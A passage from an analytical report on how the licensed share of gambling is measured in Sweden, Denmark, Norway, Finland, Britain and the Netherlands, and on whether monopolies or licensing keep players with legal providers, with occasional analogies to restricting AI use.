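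The balance later shifted. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the effects for longer and found that the reformulation had led illicit drug markets to grow and evolve. An unlicensed supplier that gains customers can expand its range and improve its distribution, so an estimate from the first year of a restriction may be too favourable.

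Finland's cuts to legal slot machines seem to have caused much less diversion. Veikkaus began removing 43 percent of its machines outside casinos and arcades in January 2020, and later required players to identify themselves and set limits on their losses. Marionneau, Selin and colleagues (2024), in *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*, analysed Veikkaus's weekly sales until July 2022 and found that online games did not make up for the lost slot machine revenue in the long term. But they had only Veikkaus's figures, which don't show whether players who left moved to foreign casino sites or stopped gambling.

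### What the formula needs, and what it leaves out

To apply the formula, researchers need to know how much legal use a restriction removed, how much of that use moved elsewhere, how harmful it became, and whether the remaining legal use became safer. For a market that opened to competition, they also need to know the amount of new use. Each of these requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy change. For example, total gambling may grow with incomes or smartphone use under any regime, so Karjalainen and colleagues compare each reforming Nordic country with neighbours whose gambling had followed a similar trend before the reform.

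The relative harm is easy to overestimate. If people with severe gambling problems prefer unlicensed sites, a survey will find a lot of harm among those sites' users, even if the sites don't add to it. The formula should use the difference in harm when the same person moves from a licensed site to an unlicensed one.

The diversion share can also mislead, because the people who move may differ from those who stop. After Norway banned slot machines in 2007, fewer people took part in almost every form of gambling except on the internet, according to studies summarised in *Using the Synthetic Control Method*. But gamblers in treatment centres reported more sports betting and internet gambling. Suppose the 40 units in the earlier example came equally from light and heavy gamblers, and each unit caused 0.5 units of harm for light gamblers and 1.5 for heavy ones. If all the heavy gamblers moved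 and all the light ones stopped, d would still be one half. With r at 1.5, the original calculation would show harm falling from 100 to 90. But harm would rise to 105, because the restriction would remove 10 units of harm from light gamblers and increase the heavy gamblers' harm from 30 to 45.

The formula also omits the cost of enforcement. The Institute of Medicine counts enforcement spending, greater state intrusion and any crime that enforcement generates as harms. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, show that when demand or supply responds little to price, each further cut in illegal production costs society more. A tax on a legal product can sometimes reduce use by more than the best level of enforcement against an illegal one. Taxation works less well when users can reach an untaxed supplier online, because the tax widens the price gap between the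 legal product and the untaxed one.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of the use that stops, so it counts 20 abandoned units as a pure gain even if people enjoyed them or found them useful. This is a serious omission for AI, where most use is probably harmless and much of it is work. A full assessment would subtract the lost benefits from the harm that the restriction prevented.

A measure of total harm doesn't show who is harmed. The Institute of Medicine cites research that found airbags reduced road deaths by 14 to 26 percent overall, even though more pedestrians and cyclists died, probably because drivers took more risks. A restriction on AI could likewise reduce total harm while shifting some of it from users to other people. Harm also doesn't always grow in proportion to use, since one person with a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

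## How is the unlicensed share of gambling measured, and how reliable are the figures?

To apply the break-even formula, a government has to know how much people gamble on unlicensed sites, and nobody has complete records of that. The licensed side is much easier. Swedish licence-holders pay tax on what players lose to them, and the tax agency's records show that the competitive market took 18.7 billion kronor in 2025. (The competitive market covers betting, online casinos and other games that rival companies may offer, but not the state lotteries.)

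*Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), the annual estimate by the Swedish gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, puts the channelisation rate, or licensed share of the market, at 84 percent. That is the average of 89 percent from a survey of players and 78 percent from web traffic. If licensed sites took 18.7 billion kronor, unlicensed sites took 2.3 billion at the survey rate and 5.3 billion, more than twice as much, at the web-traffic rate.

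### Asking players

For the survey, a polling company asks people what they staked the last time they gambled and whether the site had a Swedish licence. The regulator then divides the licensed stakes by the total. The survey covers only the last occasion because people remember that better than a month or a year of gambling. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, has rejected surveys for this purpose. According to its *Illegal online gambling* (2025), people recall their gambling spending too poorly for any later adjustment to make the results reliable.

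Very few survey respondents report using unlicensed sites. For the 2023 estimate, described in *Den offentliga kontrollen över spelmarknaden* (2024) by Spelinspektionen, the Swedish Gambling Authority, 1,511 people had gambled on the competitive market, and 48 of them said their last bet was at an unlicensed site. Those 48 people accounted for 17 percent of the money staked, so a few unusual answers could move the national figure by several points. The regulator's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) put the licensed share at 88 percent the next year, with a range of 79 to 95.

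The same cause probably explains an odd result in the 2025 survey. The licensed share of stakes was 98 percent in betting and 92 percent in online casinos, but only 89 percent in the competitive market as a whole, which consists almost entirely of betting and online gambling. The regulator also discards the top one percent of stakes in each part of the market so that extreme answers don't dominate. Some of the discarded stakes are probably real bets by heavy players, who matter most to revenue.

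Many players don't know whether a site has a licence, so survey results depend on how their answers are counted. BOS, the trade association of Sweden's online gambling companies, commissioned a survey in 2023. Marionneau and colleagues show that it gives a licensed share of 77 percent if "I don't know" counts as unlicensed and 85 percent if it counts as licensed. BOS reported the lower figure. Spelinspektionen also asks for the name of the site, and has found that players who are unsure have typically used a licensed one.

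### Counting visits

Using web traffic avoids the problem of small samples. The regulator lists unlicensed sites found through its own investigations and tips (2,186 by April 2026) and obtains commercial estimates of how often people in Sweden visit each one. It then calculates how much licensed sites earn per visit and assumes that unlicensed sites earn the same. For 2023, it estimated unlicensed revenue at 2.5 billion kronor, against 17.3 billion for licensed companies, which gives a licensed share of 87 percent. If unlicensed sites earn twice as much per visit as licensed ones, their revenue becomes 5 billion and the licensed share drops to 78 percent.

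The count of visits also has errors. The list may miss some sites, and some visitors to betting sites only watch a race. Players who use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where they are connecting from, may not be counted in the right country. The British regulator was already adding 30 percent to its figures to account for this, and it thinks VPNs may have hidden a larger share since July 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *British regulator says VPNs making it more difficult to track illegal gambling*. The Swedish count also leaves out skin betting sites, where players stake virtual items from video games, because those sites offer other services too. Skin betting sites drew 42 percent of all visits to unlicensed sites in 2025, and including them would cut the licensed share of visits from 73 to 61 percent.

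The Gambling Commission has tried to estimate losses on illegal sites by multiplying the time people spend on them by what licensed players lose per minute. But its main source for losses per minute dates from 2018 and 2019, when slots players lost about 32 pence a minute. By March 2025 the figure was 24 pence. The source also has no comparable figure for betting. The Commission decided it could not yet publish a reliable estimate.

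ATG, a Swedish company that specialises in horse-race betting, also uses web traffic, but it assumes that an unlicensed visit is worth 10 to 20 licensed ones. Marionneau and colleagues report that, from the same traffic for the third quarter of 2023, ATG estimated the licensed share at 83 percent with a multiplier of 10 and 70 percent with a multiplier of 20. The lower multiplier implies that players lose 17 kronor on unlicensed sites for every 83 on licensed ones. Doubling it raises the 17 to 34, so the licensed share becomes 83 / 117, or about 71 percent, which matches ATG's figure apart from rounding.

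ATG's figures imply that only about 2 percent of visits went to unlicensed sites, whereas Spelinspektionen, the regulator, counted 16 percent for 2023. ATG may track fewer unlicensed sites, but it doesn't say how many it tracks. Applying ATG's multiplier of 10 to the regulator's traffic data would cut the channelisation rate to about 41 percent. ATG's rate of 83 percent is close to the regulator's 87 percent only because ATG combines far fewer unlicensed visits with a far higher value for each.

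Marionneau and colleagues found no empirical basis for a multiplier of 10 or 20. They cite a Norwegian survey in which 77 percent of people who gambled offshore spent 200 kroner (17 euros) a month or less, compared with 86 percent of the monopoly's customers. These figures describe typical players, but the average depends on the heaviest spenders. The regulator's assumption that visits to licensed and unlicensed sites are equally valuable also looks doubtful, because in its own 2025 survey the 6 percent of players who had last used an unlicensed site staked 11 percent of the money, about twice as much per person as the others.

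### Buying an estimate

Many governments use figures from H2 Gambling Capital, a British research company whose *Market Data* covers more than 150 countries and other markets. H2 collects data from regulators, operators and suppliers, and fills the gaps with its own estimates. It doesn't publish its model, and officials told Marionneau and colleagues that even regulators don't fully know the model's assumptions.

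Marionneau and colleagues looked for estimates of offshore gambling in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden published between January 2010 and March 2024. They found 32 reports that gave an estimate and described how it was made. Fifteen relied mainly on H2, and 19 of the 24 that estimated shares of revenue used its data in some way. Agreement among these reports is weak evidence that they are right, because many of them repeat one company's figures.

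The researchers also tracked H2's database from October 2022 to May 2024. Its estimate of the Nordic offshore market for 2023 fell from over 1,300 million euros to under 1,000 million within months. The first figure was a forecast, so some revision was to be expected. But H2 also revises its estimates for past years, gives no margin of error and doesn't explain what new information led to a change. Reports that quoted an earlier estimate still contain the old figure.

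Officials can also repeat an H2 figure without being able to check it. In 2023 the head of the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, told a conference that the country's channelisation rate was reportedly 97.6 percent. *IAGR 2023 Conference keynote*, the Commission's published reply to a freedom of information request, traced the number to a presentation by the Danish regulator, which had taken it from H2. The Commission does not hold H2's calculation.

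H2's figures for the same country can differ greatly. Spelinspektionen used H2 data to put Sweden's channelisation rate at 91 percent for 2023, while a 2025 BOS study cites H2 for a rate of 72 percent, according to SBC News' *BOS study signals clear channelisation liabilities of Swedish Gambling*. Part of the difference may come from a change in what H2 counts, because in 2024 it still excluded black-market operators, meaning those with no European licence.

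### How Sweden arrives at 84 percent

| Channelisation rate of the competitive market, percent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player survey | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| Revenue estimated from web traffic | 87 | 82 | 78 |
| Share of visits | 84 | not used | not used |
| H2 Gambling Capital | 91 | not used | not used |
| Official figure (average) | 86 | 85 | 84 |

The survey result rose by six points while the traffic result fell by nine, so the official figure, which averages the two, suggests only a slow decline of one point a year. Changes in method probably explain some of this. The regulator used a different polling company for the 2025 survey. Its list of unlicensed sites also grew from 738 to 2,032 between the first report and the second, which would lower the traffic result even if players' habits stayed the same.

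The regulator had also asked suppliers of gambling software where their Swedish revenue came from, which gave a rate of 99 percent for 2023. Only 69 of the 180 suppliers said they could trace this revenue, and the method probably misses software used by operators that target Sweden illegally. The regulator left the result out of its average and later abandoned the method.

Averaging is a doubtful way to combine the two remaining estimates. The survey measures how much people stake on one occasion, and the traffic data measure how often they visit. If people who use unlicensed sites both visit more often and stake more each time, each method overstates the channelisation rate, and so does their average. Multiplying the two differences makes more sense. For 2025, the traffic method gives 22 kronor of unlicensed revenue for every 78 kronor of licensed revenue, assuming that all visits have equal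 value. If an unlicensed visit is worth twice as much, as the stakes in the survey suggest, the 22 becomes 44 and the rate is 78 / 122, or 64 percent. This figure is also rough, because the doubling depends on about fifty respondents and uses stakes instead of losses, but it is far below the regulator's range of 78 to 89 percent.

### Who gains from a high or a low rate

A low channelisation rate helps licensed companies argue that stricter rules or higher taxes will drive players away. It also helps foreign companies that want a government to end a monopoly. Industry paid for 11 of the 32 Nordic reports, and Marionneau and colleagues found that these reports tended to show larger unlicensed markets.

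Industry and government estimates differ little in the closest comparisons. In Denmark, an industry report and the regulator both used H2 data and put the licensed share of online gambling in 2019 at 85 and 88 percent, respectively. In Sweden, estimates of the licensed share for 2020 averaged 83 percent in industry reports and 85 percent in government ones, excluding ATG's traffic study. Larger gaps came from choices such as ATG's multiplier and BOS's treatment of "I don't know" answers, and the researchers found such choices only in industry reports. They did not grade the quality of the reports, and there were too few reports to test the effect of funding systematically.

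Officials told the researchers that companies publish overestimates to influence policy. Officials also have an interest in the figures, since a high licensed share suggests that their own system works.

An advocate can also choose among existing estimates. BOS used its 2025 study to argue that Sweden should relax its limits on bonuses, since Denmark allows more of them and keeps more gambling on licensed sites. ATG's method supports the claim about licensed gambling, putting the licensed share at 68 percent in Sweden and 90 to 95 percent in Denmark. H2, which the study also cites, put it at 72 percent in both countries.

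In Britain, the industry's lobby group, the Betting and Gaming Council, cites an estimate by H2 Gambling Capital when it argues that financial checks on customers could push them to illegal sites. H2's *UK Offshore Gambling Market Reaches Stakes of £16.6bn in 2025* (2026) puts illegal stakes at more than three times their 2019 level of about £5 billion. If the sites return 95 percent of stakes, players lost about £830 million. An earlier report for the same lobby group, by the consultancy PwC, estimated that illegal stakes had doubled to £2.8 billion in 2020. The regulator's chief executive at the time said the black market's impact "may be being exaggerated", according to Racing Post's *'A genuine menace'*. If H2's later estimate is right, PwC's figure was too low.

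### What bank data could add

Records of payments to gambling sites would show what people deposit and withdraw, without relying on memory or guessing the value of a visit. An official suggested this source to Marionneau and colleagues, but none of the 32 reports had used it. Spelinspektionen explains that banks often classify gambling payments poorly, that payments pass through intermediaries between players and sites, and that no global register of transactions exists. Cryptocurrency payments would be even harder to trace.

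Marionneau and colleagues think governments could overcome some of these obstacles by requiring banks and payment companies to share data. Banks in Finland and Norway already block payments to some gambling companies, so they must be able to recognise those payments. Even a sample of accounts could show how much more, if anything, people lose per visit on unlicensed sites.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

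Without such data, a difference of a few points between countries or years means little. The Swedish regulator's main estimates of the licensed share in 2023 ranged from 83 to 91 percent, and the low end falls to 78 percent if unlicensed visits were worth twice as much. Even the direction of a small change can depend on the method. ATG's estimate rose from 69–82 percent in late 2024 to 72–84 percent in late 2025, according to SBC News' *Sweden’s black market battle slowly being won, says racing operator* (2026), while the regulator's traffic estimate fell from 82 percent for 2024 to 78 percent for 2025.

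A change in the licensed share also has to be checked against the amounts of money in the legal and offshore markets. In Finland the share fell rapidly after 2019, but H2's data suggest that this happened because the legal market shrank rather than because offshore gambling grew.

Larger differences are more consistent across methods. Swedish online casinos have a lower licensed share than betting in the regulator's survey (92 against 98 percent in 2025), its traffic data (68 against 95) and H2's estimates (62 against 83 in the BOS study). The licensed share was also higher in Denmark and in Sweden after 2019, which license competing companies, than under the Finnish and Norwegian monopolies, both in surveys that counted players and in estimates of revenue.

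## Did gambling monopolies keep players with the legal provider?

The Finnish and Norwegian monopolies kept most of their players but lost a large part of the money. About 7 percent of Finns gamble on unlicensed sites in a year, and those sites take about half of what Finns lose gambling online. In Norway, about 5 percent of people use unlicensed sites in a year, and foreign sites take roughly 30 percent of the money in the games where they compete. After Denmark and Sweden gave up their online monopolies, the legal share of online gambling in both countries rose from under half to between 80 and 90 percent. Part of that rise came from foreign companies becoming legal, which let many players stay with the same companies.

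### How to compare four countries

To separate a reform's effect from growth that would have happened anyway, Karjalainen and colleagues compared each reforming country with neighbours that had not reformed. They set average revenue in the years before the reform to 100 for both the reforming country and its neighbours. Any gap that opened after the reform is an estimate of its effect, provided that revenues had been changing at similar rates before it. The countries need not have started at the same revenue level.

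The researchers compared Denmark, which reformed in 2012, with Sweden, Norway and Finland, which all still had monopolies. For Sweden's 2019 reform, they used only Norway and Finland. They had first looked for a comparison within each country, but each reform took effect nationwide on a single day, so no region was unaffected. Games that stayed under monopoly, such as lotteries, were also unsuitable because they would have moved online at a different pace anyway.

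The researchers used H2 Gambling Capital's figures for unlicensed revenue because they formed the longest consistent series. They checked these figures against other sources and judged that using those sources instead would not change the results much.

The table gives their figures for the four countries. The three national rates from H2 are for 2023, and the Finnish rates are for 2021.

| | Denmark | Sweden | Norway | Finland |
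|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online betting and casino games | Licensing since 2012 | Licensing since 2019 | Monopoly | Monopoly until July 2027 |
| Legal share of online losses, earlier | 30–50% (2003–2011) | Under 50% (2018) | 44% (2010) | 52–65% (2019) |
| Legal share of online losses, latest in the comparison | 90% | 91% | 71% | 49–52% |
| Legal share of all gambling losses | 94% | 94% | 82% | 65–68% |
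| People who gamble on unlicensed sites | 1% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Losses per adult per year | €310 | €310 | €290 | €340 |

The earlier Finnish range is there because Marionneau and colleagues list two estimates of the monopoly's share of online spending in 2019, 65 percent from H2 and 52 percent from a population survey. If the survey was right, the monopoly had already lost about half of online spending by then and has lost little since.

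### Denmark after 2012

Denmark opened sports betting and online casino games to competition in 2012, and added horse-race betting and bingo in 2018. The regulator issued about 60 licences in the first year. Six years after the reform, licensed revenue was more than 50 percent above its earlier average in Denmark, but less than 10 percent above it in the neighbouring countries. Unlicensed revenue had fallen by about 25 percent in Denmark and grown by more than 170 percent in the neighbouring countries. Total gambling in Denmark grew slightly faster than the neighbours' average but no faster than in Norway, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for purchasing power.

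Before the reform, roughly 85 of every 100 kroner that Danes lost went to legal providers and 15 to unlicensed ones. Six years later, for every 100 kroner lost before the reform, Danes lost about 128 to legal providers and 11 to unlicensed ones, a total of 139 and a legal share of 92 percent. If both amounts had grown as they did in the neighbouring countries, they would have reached about 94 and 41, a total of 134 and a legal share of 70 percent. By this rough estimate, the reform took about 30 kroner away from unlicensed sites and added about 5 kroner of new gambling.

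By the earlier condition for opening a market, that trade reduces harm if a krone lost on an unlicensed site is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as one lost on a licensed site. This threshold depends heavily on how fast unlicensed gambling grew in the other countries, which is the least reliable number in the comparison. If it doubled there instead of rising by 170 percent, the reform moved only 19 kroner away from unlicensed sites and added 15 kroner of new losses, which raises the threshold to 1.8.

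H2 estimates that the legal share of online gambling rose from nearly 70 percent in 2012 to about 90 percent in recent years. An older industry report that also used H2 data gave 60 percent for 2012, so H2 has probably raised its estimate for that year, and the revision may explain some of the first jump. Separately, the Danish regulator estimates that visits to unlicensed sites fell by nearly 90 percent between 2017 and 2023, which supports the later improvement. The latest Danish government figure that Marionneau and colleagues found for the legal share was 90 percent, for 2023.

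### Sweden after 2019

Sweden's change was faster. In 2019 it opened betting, online casino games and online bingo to competition and kept lotteries, scratch cards and slot machines for the state. Licensed revenue rose by about 40 percent in the first year, while in Norway and Finland it hardly changed. Unlicensed revenue fell by about 60 percent. H2 estimates that the legal share of online gambling rose from less than 50 percent in 2018 to about 82 percent in 2019. The Swedish Agency for Public Management, which evaluated the reform for the government in 2022, estimated that the share was about 87 percent in 2021.

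The reform may also have increased gambling, though this is less certain. In 2018 about 70 of every 100 kronor went to legal providers and 30 to unlicensed ones. A 40 percent rise in the legal amount and a 60 percent fall in the unlicensed amount gives 98 and 12, or 110 in total, so the Swedish market seems to have grown by 10 percent in a year when its neighbours' markets were flat.

The Swedish agency doubted figures of this kind. The recorded market grew by 21 percent from 2018 to 2021, even though the reform had introduced a national self-exclusion register, limits on bonuses and a duty to look after customers, all of which should have reduced gambling. The agency concluded that earlier estimates had missed some of the unlicensed play. If unlicensed sites really took 40 kronor in 2018, and the 2019 figure was accurate, the total was 110 kronor in both years and the reform added nothing.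 The agency did not think this explained all the growth, because licensed revenue kept rising after 2019. Karjalainen and colleagues also think the reform may have increased gambling somewhat, and they call it almost certain that it increased gambling on legal sites.

The pandemic began about a year after the Swedish reform, and Finland restricted daily life much more than Sweden did. Finland was also removing slot machines and requiring players to identify themselves, so any gap that opened between the two countries in 2020 or 2021 has several possible causes. The 2019 results are a more reliable comparison, and most of the change in the legal share happened that year.

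### Companies that became legal

The legal share of gambling can rise without players changing where they play. In Swedish surveys from 2014 and 2015, the online casinos that respondents named most often were Unibet, Betsson and LeoVegas, followed by the state company Svenska Spel. The three private companies had no Swedish licence at the time, but obtained one when the market opened in January 2019. Customers who stayed with them were then counted as playing with a licensed provider.

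Players still benefited, because their casino now had to check the self-exclusion register and follow Swedish rules on bonuses. The state gained tax revenue, which roughly made up for the smaller profits of its own company, Svenska Spel. The reform kept players with legal providers, but Svenska Spel, the old provider, lost market share. Its share of the whole Swedish market fell from 37 percent in 2018 to 27 percent in 2023, and its share of the legal market fell from 52 to 29 percent.

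The equivalent for AI would be licensing the foreign companies whose models a country's residents already use, which would make the legal share jump on the first day. A government that licensed only one developer would instead have to persuade or force users to switch.

H2 left out black-market sites when Marionneau and colleagues collected their data, so the change in the law also affects its measurements. Licensing turned many grey sites into legal ones. The remaining unlicensed sites included more black-market ones, so H2's rates of about 90 percent for Denmark and Sweden are probably too high. Even the 72 percent that the BOS study attributes to H2 for both countries is well above the rates before the reforms, although those earlier rates would also be lower if H2 had counted black-market sites.

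Sweden's regulator, Spelinspektionen, counts unlicensed sites. It puts the legal share for 2025 at 96 percent in betting and 81 percent in online casinos. Its survey and traffic data differ most for online casinos, the main product of unlicensed sites, so the size of the lasting gain in legal share is least certain there.

### Finland's monopoly without a fence

Finland tightened the rules on its state monopoly, Veikkaus, and did less than its neighbours to hinder foreign sites. FCCA's *Half of Finnish online gambling money is spent outside the state monopoly* estimates that Finns lost between 520 and 590 million euros outside the monopoly in 2021, about half of their online losses and about a third of their total losses. The estimate deserves more trust than most because it uses revenue figures from gambling companies rather than only players' memories.

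Finland's monopoly, Veikkaus, lost the most market share in games where customers can choose freely between providers. A Finnish estimate based mainly on H2 data put its share of online casino revenue at 42 percent in 2021 and an expected 37 percent in 2024. Its share of sports betting was expected to fall from 35 to 29 percent. It kept all of the lottery market, where foreign sites offer little competition. A national average that includes lotteries therefore overstates a monopoly's share of the products the government most wants to control.

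Most Finns nevertheless stayed with Veikkaus. Its chief executive, Olli Sarekoski, told SBC News in 2026 that it has perhaps three million registered customers in a country of 5.7 million people. It lost a small group of heavy spenders. The FCCA found that people who played only Veikkaus's games lost about 340 euros a year on average, while some of those who played mainly elsewhere lost more than 10,000. *Renewal of the Finnish gambling legislation* (Nikkinen, 2025) reports that 2.2 percent of gamblers accounted for half of all spending in a 2023 survey by Finland's public health institute.

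The fall in Finland's legal share is partly a side effect of a policy that succeeded in reducing gambling losses. Finns lost about 450 euros per adult a year in the late 2010s and about 340 in 2023, while losses in the other three countries stayed near 300. If a third of the 340 euros now goes to unlicensed sites, that is about 113 euros. If the unlicensed amount was also 113 euros when the total was 450, the legal share would have fallen from 75 to 67 percent with no increase in losses to unlicensed sites.

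Marionneau and colleagues favour this explanation for the drop after 2019. Karjalainen and colleagues, using the same company's data, report that unlicensed gambling in Finland was still growing after 2019. The two accounts are compatible if the legal market shrank by much more than the unlicensed one grew. The pandemic, the removal of machines and compulsory identification all reduced legal play in those years.

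### Norway's monopoly with a fence

Norway kept its monopoly too, but made foreign sites harder to reach, pay and advertise. From 2014 it also let the state company, Norsk Tipping, sell online casino games so that it could compete with them. H2 estimates that the legal share of Norwegian online gambling rose from 44 percent in 2010 to 71 percent in 2023. The regulator's own figure for 2023 was 68 percent. Norway's share rose while Finland's fell, and this contrast is the main evidence that Norway's measures worked. The measures came in gradually, so there is no single date for comparing the two countries before and after.

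In Denmark, licensed revenue grew strongly while unlicensed revenue shrank. In Norway after 2021, unlicensed revenue also fell, but licensed revenue stayed about the same, according to Marionneau and colleagues' reading of H2's data. Taken at face value, this means that much of the lost unlicensed play stopped altogether, which is the best outcome for a government that wants less gambling. But the gap in H2's data affects Norway too. The largest foreign companies have mostly withdrawn from the country, and if some of their customers went to sites with no European licence, H2 would have recorded their move as a fall in unlicensed gambling.

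The newest figures are from the Norwegian gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, whose *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) estimates that foreign companies took between 1.7 and 2.1 billion kroner in 2025. (Norsk Rikstoto holds the monopoly on horse-race betting.) The estimate is higher than the one for 2024, but the regulator does not conclude that unlicensed gambling grew, because it had to use different sources. The better-known sites have been driven out of Norway, and the companies that left no longer supply the revenue figures it used to rely on, so the remaining unlicensed gambling is harder to measure.

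The same 1.9 billion kroner, the middle of that range, gives very different rates depending on the market one compares it with:

- Of all gambling in Norway, including lottery tickets and scratch cards bought in shops, 87 percent was legal.
- Of all online gambling, including lottery tickets bought online, about 83 percent was legal.
- Of the online games in which foreign sites compete, 69 percent was legal, or 64 percent without horse racing.

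The regulator publishes the first and third figures, and the second follows from its revenue data. Someone could cite any of the three as Norway's channelisation rate. The third is the closest match for Sweden's 84 percent figure for its competitive market.

Surveys suggest a much larger shift to the monopoly, but the biggest drop in foreign play may partly reflect a change in survey method. Of Norwegians who played online casino games, 44 percent said in 2022 that they had last played at a foreign company. That fell to 18 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 the regulator switched from telephone interviews, which had undercounted Norsk Tipping's online customers (by 29 percent in 2022), to a web panel, which overcounts them. The later fall from 18 to 10 percent is more credible because the method stayed the same, although each year's figure is based on only about 150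 casino players.

Norsk Tipping's own estimates show slower gains, from 62 percent of the casino market in 2023 to 65 percent in 2025, and from 85 to 88 percent of sports betting over the same period.

The monopoly gained ground partly by selling more of its riskiest product, online casino games. The number of players doubled to more than 200,000 in about five years after launch, and had doubled again to 400,000 by 2025. Nearly 50,000 of those customers were new in the last year. Lotteritilsynet welcomes the monopoly's strong position against foreign sites but worries about how so many casino players will affect problem gambling in the years ahead. It does not know how many of them would otherwise have played abroad and how many would not have played at all, and both numbers are needed for the break-even calculation.

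Relying on one company also exposes every customer to that company's faults. Norsk Tipping ran extra lottery draws incorrectly for about ten years, which affected several million players. For four months in 2024, customers using its iPhone or iPad app could not exclude themselves from gambling. The regulator found these faults and fined the company 46 million and 36 million kroner, which it could hardly have done to a site abroad. But customers had no other legal provider to turn to in the meantime.

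### What the comparison can support

Karjalainen and colleagues conclude that a government can reach a high channelisation rate with either a monopoly or a licensing system, and that the details of the rules and their enforcement matter more than which system it chooses. They add that licensing seems to have raised the rate more effectively than Norway's strengthened monopoly. Both judgements fit the evidence, although the first is generous to monopolies, since Norway improved a great deal but still has a lower rate than Denmark or Sweden on every measure in the comparison.

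The gap between Sweden and Norway is probably smaller than the 91 and 71 percent in the table suggest. The two regulators' 2025 figures, which cover only games open to foreign competition, are 78 to 89 percent for Sweden and 66 to 72 percent for Norway. Both regulators' traffic estimates give every visit the same value, so both rates may be too high.

The study covers only two reforms and at most three comparison countries, too few to distinguish a reform's effect statistically from an unusual national trend. Each reform also combined several changes. Sweden introduced competition together with new player protections, new taxes and stricter limits on bonuses, so the study can estimate only their combined effect.

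The comparison countries were also changing. Norway put its first foreign companies on a list for payment blocking in 2017, two years before the Swedish reform. If the blocking was already reducing unlicensed play, comparing Sweden with Norway understates what Swedish licensing achieved. Finland's measures against legal slot machines held down its legal revenue, which makes Sweden's growth look larger by comparison.

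These problems affect the size of the estimates more than their direction. The legal share rose sharply in both countries in the first year of licensing. The two rises came seven years apart and were compared with different neighbours, so a coincidence is possible but unlikely. The only evidence that a monopoly can achieve a similar rise comes from Norway.

Maarten Haijer, head of the European Gaming and Betting Association, argues in SBC News' *Maarten Haijer* that nearly 20 years of European experience clearly favour licensing several companies for every online game, and that Norway and Iceland will have to follow. His association represents companies that want to enter those markets. The Nordic figures support him on the share of gambling that takes place with legal providers, but they do not show that an open market is the only way to increase that share.

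### Finland's reform of 2027

Finland's online gambling market is due to open to competition on 1 July 2027. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government promised in 2023 to open it by January 2026, then proposed January 2027. In December 2025, 94 percent of members of parliament voted for the bill to open the market, and President Alexander Stubb signed it in January 2026. SBC News expects more than 50 betting companies to enter.

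The new licences will cover horse racing, online betting and online casino games, while scratch cards and land-based casinos will stay with Veikkaus. Companies will pay 22 percent of their gross gambling revenue in tax, well below the 37.8 percent in the Netherlands and 40 percent on online games in Britain. They may advertise on television, on radio and in public places and sponsor sport, but may not pay other websites to send them customers.

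Unusually for a monopolist, Veikkaus supported the change. Sarekoski says that about half of gambling volume went outside the official system in 2024, and that his company had to obey limits on losses, jackpots and marketing that its foreign competitors ignored. He expects the legal share to reach 80 percent or slightly more. He has a commercial interest, since Veikkaus will be able to compete under looser rules and still keep its exclusive products.

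Finland could reach an 80 percent rate with or without an increase in gambling. Suppose Finns lose 100 euros online, split equally between legal and unlicensed sites. If unlicensed losses fall by 60 percent, as they did in Sweden's first year, and all of that money moves to legal sites, the legal share reaches 80 percent and total losses stay the same. If unlicensed losses only halve, to 25 euros, legal losses have to double to 100 euros to produce the same rate, and Finns lose a quarter more than before. The government will need to publish both amounts as well as the ratio to show which has happened.

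Nikkinen, a gambling researcher at the University of Helsinki, expects some increase in gambling and harm because the government's own proposal says the reform will probably make gambling more visible through marketing. He also criticises the decision to let Veikkaus keep slot machines in shops, where people with gambling problems cannot easily avoid them. He considers slot games equally harmful online and offline, and argues that a reform meant to treat all companies alike leaves Veikkaus with a privilege in a dangerous product.

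## Why do players use unlicensed sites, and what brings them back?

The Netherlands opened its online gambling market to competition in October 2021, and about two-fifths of the money that Dutch players lose online still goes to unlicensed sites. Finland therefore can't count on reaching 80 percent just by licensing more companies.

Most of the known reasons players leave the legal market come from rules that only licensed companies have to follow. These companies must limit deposits, pay gambling tax, leave out some products and turn away people who have excluded themselves from gambling. Many of these rules exist to protect players, so a government that loosens them to win players back gives up some of that protection. A government can also make unlicensed sites harder to find, reach and pay. Norway has made progress this way, but researchers have rarely been able to measure the effect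 of any single tool.

### Deposit limits and taxes in the Netherlands

Ksa introduced deposit limits for Dutch licence-holders in October 2024. The government then raised the gambling tax, which is usually charged on gross gambling revenue, from 30.5 to 34.2 percent in January 2025 and to 37.8 percent in January 2026. Licensed online revenue grew by 4.9 percent in 2024 but fell by 18.5 percent in 2025, and Ksa named both the limits and the tax among the causes in its *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The causes were almost certainly specific to the Netherlands, since H2 estimates that licensed online gambling in the European Union grew by 11 percent in 2025.

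The timing suggests that the limits had more effect than the tax. *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), by Ksa and the finance ministry, found that online revenue dropped sharply once the limits began, then stayed fairly stable through the first tax rise. Revenue edged up to 321 million euros in the first quarter after the second rise. They saw no sign of a strong tax effect, although they could not separate the tax from other changes.

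The tax could still have had some effect even if revenue was stable. Suppose a site keeps 5 euros of every 100 staked. After tax at 30.5 percent, it has 3.48 euros left. To have the same amount left at 37.8 percent, it must keep 5.59 euros, which lowers its payout from 95 to 94.4 percent of stakes. Its players then lose 12 percent more per euro staked, so they could stake about a tenth less without reducing the site's revenue. Some of the lost stakes could have gone abroad.

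Tax revenue rose far less than the government had planned. It expected an extra 108 million euros in 2025 and got about 2 million. For 2026 it had planned 216 million more than in 2024, but Ksa and the ministry now forecast 57 million. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that the higher rate alone brought in 83 million euros in 2025, but that other changes, including the deposit limits, cancelled nearly all of it by shrinking taxable revenue. The state also earned less from the two gambling companies in which it owns shares, because the tax reduced their profits.

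Before the tax rise, Atlas Research's *Verhoging van de kansspelbelasting* warned that online companies would have to make drastic cuts and that some might leave. Little of this has happened so far. One company stopped trading in the second half of 2025, and the three largest lost market share to smaller rivals. The forecast left out the new limits, which turned out to matter more than the tax rise.

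### Did the missing money go to unlicensed sites?

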